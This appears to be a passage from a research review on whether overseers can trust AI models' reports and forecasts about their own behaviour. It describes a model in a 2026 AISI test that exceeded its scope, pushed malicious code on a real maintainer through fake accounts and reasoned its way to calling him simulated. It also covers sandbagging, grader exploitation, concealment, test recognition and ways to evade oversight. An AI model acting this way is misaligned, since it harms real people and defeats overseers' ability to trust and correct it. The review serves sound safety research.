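The labels about hints resemble the cognitive feedback that psychologists give people, because they show how a cue affects a judgment. Cognitive information describes how a forecaster uses cues, while task information describes the cues and the outcomes. The two become the same when the outcome is the forecaster's own answer. If a hint changes Qwen's answer from B to A, that fact describes both how Qwen uses the hint and what Qwen is trying to predict. Balzer and colleagues found that cognitive information alone did not help people predict baseball results, but this gives little reason to expect these labels to fail, because those people were not predicting their own answers.

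The labels also have an advantage over most human cognitive feedback because they measure a cue's effect directly. Guo and colleagues removed the cue and ran the model again, whereas an analyst usually has to infer a person's weights from many judgments, and correlated cues can be hard to separate. But each label covers a single case. The model isn't given a general weight for hints and has to learn the pattern from thousands of examples.

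Self-CTRL's agreement score is closer to functional validity information, because it measures a match without showing what to change. The coin experiment mostly used outcome feedback, because the training program scored each stated probability against recorded flips.

The written reports in Karvonen and colleagues' study were the most detailed feedback in any of these experiments, listing likely causes, rejected causes and the measured effect of each change to the prompt. The models still learned more reliably from yes-or-no answers, although experiments with people would suggest that detailed feedback should help more than outcomes alone. One likely reason is that the yes-or-no answers came from measured results, while the reports' causes were an investigating model's interpretation, which Karvonen and colleagues expect was often incomplete or partly wrong.

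## Whether overseers can rely on what a model says about itself

A model does little harm if it misdescribes how a hint affects its quiz answers. Overseers need self-reports more when the behaviour is harmful. A model can pick up such behaviour in training without its developers noticing, and someone may even have trained the model to hide it. Two studies from 2026 had some success getting models to report such behaviour.

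### Models made harmful by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on narrow, flawed data can make it harmful in ways unrelated to the data, an effect called emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models' descriptions of themselves reflect this change in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then tried to reverse the effect by training the same models on correct answers or secure code.

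To measure harm, the researchers gave each model 320 prompts designed to provoke abuse, stereotypes or dangerous advice, and counted only the worst of ten responses to each. They also asked each model to describe itself on six pairs of traits, including good or evil, honest or dishonest, and harmless or harmful. The model saw no examples of its own behaviour and answered in several ways, such as choosing a word, giving a number, or replying to an unrelated question in one of two languages that stood for the two traits.

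On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' ratings of their own misalignment averaged 0.04 at the start, 0.53 after the harmful training and 0.19 after the retraining. Across the 15 versions, these ratings correlated with measured harm at 0.79. Some versions were untouched and others badly damaged, so roughly accurate self-ratings would be enough to produce a correlation this high.

The self-ratings were least reliable after retraining. Among the models trained on trivia, retraining cut the average self-rating from 0.62 to 0.14, but measured harm fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. Harm fell much further in the full-sized GPT-4.1, from 0.80 to 0.18, but the smaller models stayed considerably more harmful than they rated themselves. A developer who relied on those ratings to check whether the retraining had worked would have released the smaller models too early.

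Another possible explanation for the trivia results is that a model that has learned to give wrong answers calls itself evil because that answer is wrong. This is less plausible for the models trained on insecure code, whose self-ratings also rose, though only to 0.36.

### Training models to disclose hidden behaviour

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report what they had learned in fine-tuning. They made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with behaviours that the researchers had chosen. One copy played down fire risks, for example, and another added new mistakes when asked to correct spelling.

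The researchers then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could attach to any copy. At each step they attached it to several copies and asked each one a general question, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics. They adjusted the adapter to make each copy more likely to describe itself correctly, and left the copies unchanged. Because one adapter had to work for every copy, it had to draw on whatever made each one different rather than memorise a description. In a second round, they trained the adapter to favour accurate reports over invented ones.

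An auditor attaches the adapter only to question a model, so the model that people use doesn't change. This avoids a problem with some of Blandfort and Pawar's trained models, whose behaviour drifted during training so that their self-descriptions matched their earlier behaviour.

The main test used 56 models from AuditBench, each of which has one of 14 concerning behaviours and was trained not to admit it. An investigating agent with access to the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The agent made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right, so a human overseer would still have up to ten leads to check. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

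Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on models unlike any in its training:

- Nine models answered harmful requests written in a cipher but behaved normally otherwise. A program that summarised the adapter's reports into five guesses identified the problem 57.8% of the time. The reports mentioned that the models complied with harmful requests, but not the cipher.
- One model had learned dozens of habits that exploited flaws in an automated grader. It disclosed 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never disclosed the objective behind them, which was to score well with the grader.
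- Two models deliberately underperformed on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. With the adapter, 33.0% of their responses reported sandbagging of some kind, but so did 15.8% of responses from similar models that did not sandbag.

Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify the two sandbagging models reliably, so even a weak signal was progress. But a single report would be poor evidence. If one model in ten sandbags, one response in which a model reports sandbagging raises the chance that it does so from 10% to only about 19%. An auditor would have to ask many questions and compare how often the model reports sandbagging with how often other models do.

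The adapter also works less well on habits that a model had before the adapter's training began. For two such behaviours, the rates of correct reports were 8% and 10%, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours afterwards. This could limit its use on a newly developed model, whose worst habits may date from its original training. Although the AuditBench models had learned not to confess under questioning, they had not learned to resist an adapter.

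Joglekar and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models to confess misconduct after committing it. Overseers can compare such a confession with a record of what the model did. It may help them find misconduct they would otherwise miss, but it comes too late to help them decide whether the model should start the task.

### The July 2026 cybersecurity test

In July 2026, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) produced a serious case of a model acting against what it would say when asked. AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters turned off, to find out what models can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test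 in 9 of its 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test, then used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer was a real person, but the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) concluded that it caused no real-world harm.

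Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed this run at AISI with several models. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full record with a summary and continue from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the scope of the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another model made up the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave a model the same summary and asked it questions about the maintainer.

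With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it carried on with the attack in every replay, even when given all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Five other models also frequently continued in situations where, when asked, they said that continuing would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models clearly contradicted their answers by continuing. The table also shows how often, in a separate test with 100 invented scenarios, each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the scope of its task.

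| Model | Continued despite saying it would harm a real person | Continued despite saying the maintainer was real | Tried to deliver malicious code in the separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Frequently | Clear gap | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Frequently | Clear gap | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Frequently | Clear gap | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Frequently | Slight gap at most | 7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Frequently | Slight gap at most | 0.3% |
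| GPT-5.5 | Frequently | Slight gap at most | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Did not attack | Did not attack | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Left out | Left out | 32% |

The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay analysis because its outputs so often expressed suspicion that it was in a simulation. In the separate test, its outputs in 89% of runs included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% result is hard to interpret.

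Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in replays but almost never carried one out in the separate test, possibly because the replays began with an attack already under way. Even a model that correctly predicts that it would not start an attack could be wrong about whether it would continue one already under way.

The question about harm may also have made the model think about harming people, which it would not have done while busy with a technical problem. In the replays where models continued, they explicitly considered harm in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model.

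### Judging an act is different from forecasting it

A model that says an attack would harm someone has not predicted that it will refrain, just as a person can believe that speeding is dangerous and still expect to speed on the way home. If Mythos 5 had also given itself a 95% chance of continuing, its forecast would have been good and very useful to an overseer.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe asking the model whether the maintainer was real, whether the attack would harm a real person, whether it was in scope and whether it would help with the task. Their results show that a model's judgment of an act can be a poor guide to whether it will commit the act. But they don't report asking the model what it would do next, so the results don't measure how well it predicts its own behaviour.

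Researchers could add such a measurement fairly easily. The replays already show how often a model continues from a given summary. Researchers would need to give the model the same summary in a separate conversation, ask how likely it is to continue, and score the answer against that rate.

The timing of the question would matter. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of an attack, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. A second model reviewed the results of Mythos 5's actions and judged them to be evidence against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for a link in 1.

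Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for its conclusion. For example, the project's files included instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 took these as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every argument the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning and think it probably served the goal of completing the task.

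Motivated reasoning could make a model's forecast wrong even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. If Mythos 5 has concluded that its target is simulated, it may put the chance of harming a real person close to zero while it prepares to harm one. Motivated reasoning can also mislead an overseer who reads the model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in an earlier incident, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning had justified it.

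### Rare acts and undetected ones

Training on outcomes might seem to be the remedy, since it would penalise a model for denying what it goes on to do. But the penalty almost disappears when the act is rare. For a true probability *p* and a forecast *q*, a wrong forecast adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected Brier score. If a model has a 0.001 chance of a harmful act and claims that the chance is zero, it loses an average of

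(0 − 0.001)² = 0.000001.

If its chance were 0.1, the penalty for the same denial would be 0.01, ten thousand times as large. Almost any other influence in training, such as a slight preference for answers that sound harmless, could outweigh a penalty of one in a million. Models already tend to describe themselves flatteringly, and this training would do little to stop them.

The outcomes would also be sparse. If an act has a probability of 0.001, there is a 37% chance that it never happens in 1,000 trials, in which case the training data would completely support the denial.

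An overseer could still need to know the difference between 0.001 and zero. If the act would do $1 million of damage, a 0.001 chance of it costs $1,000 on average, which would easily justify a $100 review. The Brier score doesn't account for these stakes. The logarithmic score penalizes errors about small probabilities more heavily. Stating 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.001 adds about 0.0014 to the average penalty under the logarithmic score, compared with 0.0000008 under the Brier score. But the logarithmic score's penalties have no upper limit, which can distort a model's behaviour when the same reward also trains its actions.

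Developers could make the training more effective by finding situations where the act is more common. Suppose the overall rate of 0.001 comes from one situation in a hundred, in which the chance is 10%. If developers train the model only on those situations, the penalty for denial is the full 0.01 each time. This approach works only if developers can find such situations and the forecasts carry over to the situations the model meets in real use.

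Undetected acts cause a different problem. If a model commits a harmful act in 2% of tasks and its developers detect half of these acts, their records will show

0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01.

Training will therefore teach the model to forecast 1%. Missed harm always pulls forecasts towards zero, unlike random grading errors, which pull them towards 50%. Developers who know their detection rate can divide the forecast by it to recover the true figure. They can estimate that rate by planting known cases and counting how many they catch, though planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

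If developers detect some behaviours more reliably than others, a less common behaviour can also appear to be the more common one. Suppose a model cheats on tests in 4% of tasks and leaks data in 2%, and its developers catch a quarter of the cheating and nine-tenths of the leaks. Their records will show cheating in 1% of tasks and leaks in 1.8%, so the model will learn that leaks are more common. In effect, it will have learned to predict how often its developers catch it. A model trying to avoid oversight could use those predictions.

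The AISI incident shows how easily such acts can escape notice. *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that AISI's security team first noticed data leaving a testing system in an unusual way. The institute reviewed 122 runs by several models only after this, and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. If nobody had looked back, a training program would probably have recorded those runs as ordinary successes or failures at the challenge. People who learn from experience have a similar problem when they never find out about some of the outcomes.

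### Models with a reason to mislead

Suppose a model can accurately forecast its own harmful acts but tends to hide them from its overseers. If it can tell when developers are scoring its forecasts, it could answer honestly then and deny the harmful acts at other times. It would get the same test results and the same training reward as a model that is always honest. More training of this kind could therefore make the dishonest model better at forecasting its own behaviour without making it any more honest when it isn't being scored.

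Current models can sometimes recognise a test. In the separate test of 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified this purpose 45% of the time. Newer Anthropic models recognised the purpose more often and attacked much less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they knew they were being evaluated.

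If AISI's explanation is right, even an honest forecast could mislead an overseer. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could correctly forecast that it will do no harm in the test, and earn a perfect score. The overseer would learn nothing from that score about what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test.

These findings don't show that any of the models knowingly gave false reports about themselves. The AuditBench models did conceal their behaviour, but only because researchers had trained them to. The AuditBench results show that concealment is possible and that ordinary questioning may not overcome it, but they don't show how often it would arise by accident.

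Unannounced checks on real work would make selective honesty harder. Suppose overseers check a random 5% of a model's tasks and the model can't tell which. The average penalty for a false forecast is then 0.05 × (*q* − *p*)², so the model still scores best by forecasting honestly. But this is only a twentieth of the penalty under full checking, and even the full penalty is tiny for rare acts.

### Using a forecast to direct attention

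An overseer can find a model's forecasts of its own behaviour useful without believing them. Suppose a model carries out 10,000 tasks, 100 of them harmfully, and reviewers have time to examine 500. If they choose at random, they will find about 5 of the harmful ones. If they instead examine the 500 tasks with the highest forecasts of harm and find 30, the forecasts have helped them find six times as many, even though they missed 70.

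However, the reviewers could also use an outside predictor, such as a separate model that reads each task, or a record of how other models behave in similar situations. If the outside predictor finds 40 of the 100, the model's own forecasts are worth collecting only if they are much easier to get or pick out cases that the outside predictor misses. Overseers can check whether they do by comparing both sets of forecasts with what the model does.

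For this purpose the forecasts only need to be in the right order, and asking for a percentage may not be the best way to get that order. Blandfort and Pawar described two situations to a model and asked in which one it was more likely to show a behaviour. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.22 with the model's measured rates, compared with 0.04 when they asked for each rate directly. They suggest that comparisons work better partly because the model doesn't have to state an incriminating number.

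An overseer can also run the model in invented situations similar to the ones of interest. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, this method predicted behaviour poorly on average (0.14) and was the most expensive one they tried. But in the scenarios where an agent could blackmail someone or leak secrets, it scored 0.56, the best result of any method, against 0.26 for the model's own comparisons and 0.18 for its predictions from the opening of each scenario. This was only one of nine evaluations, so the advantage may not hold for other serious harms.

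A model's high forecasts of harm are safer to act on than its low ones. A low forecast is a poor reason to drop other safeguards, because if it is wrong it can let harm through, whereas a mistaken high forecast only wastes a reviewer's time. Reviewers also need to check a random sample of tasks with low forecasts to learn what the forecasts miss. If they check 100 such tasks and find no harm, the true rate of harm among all tasks with low forecasts could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks that find no harm.
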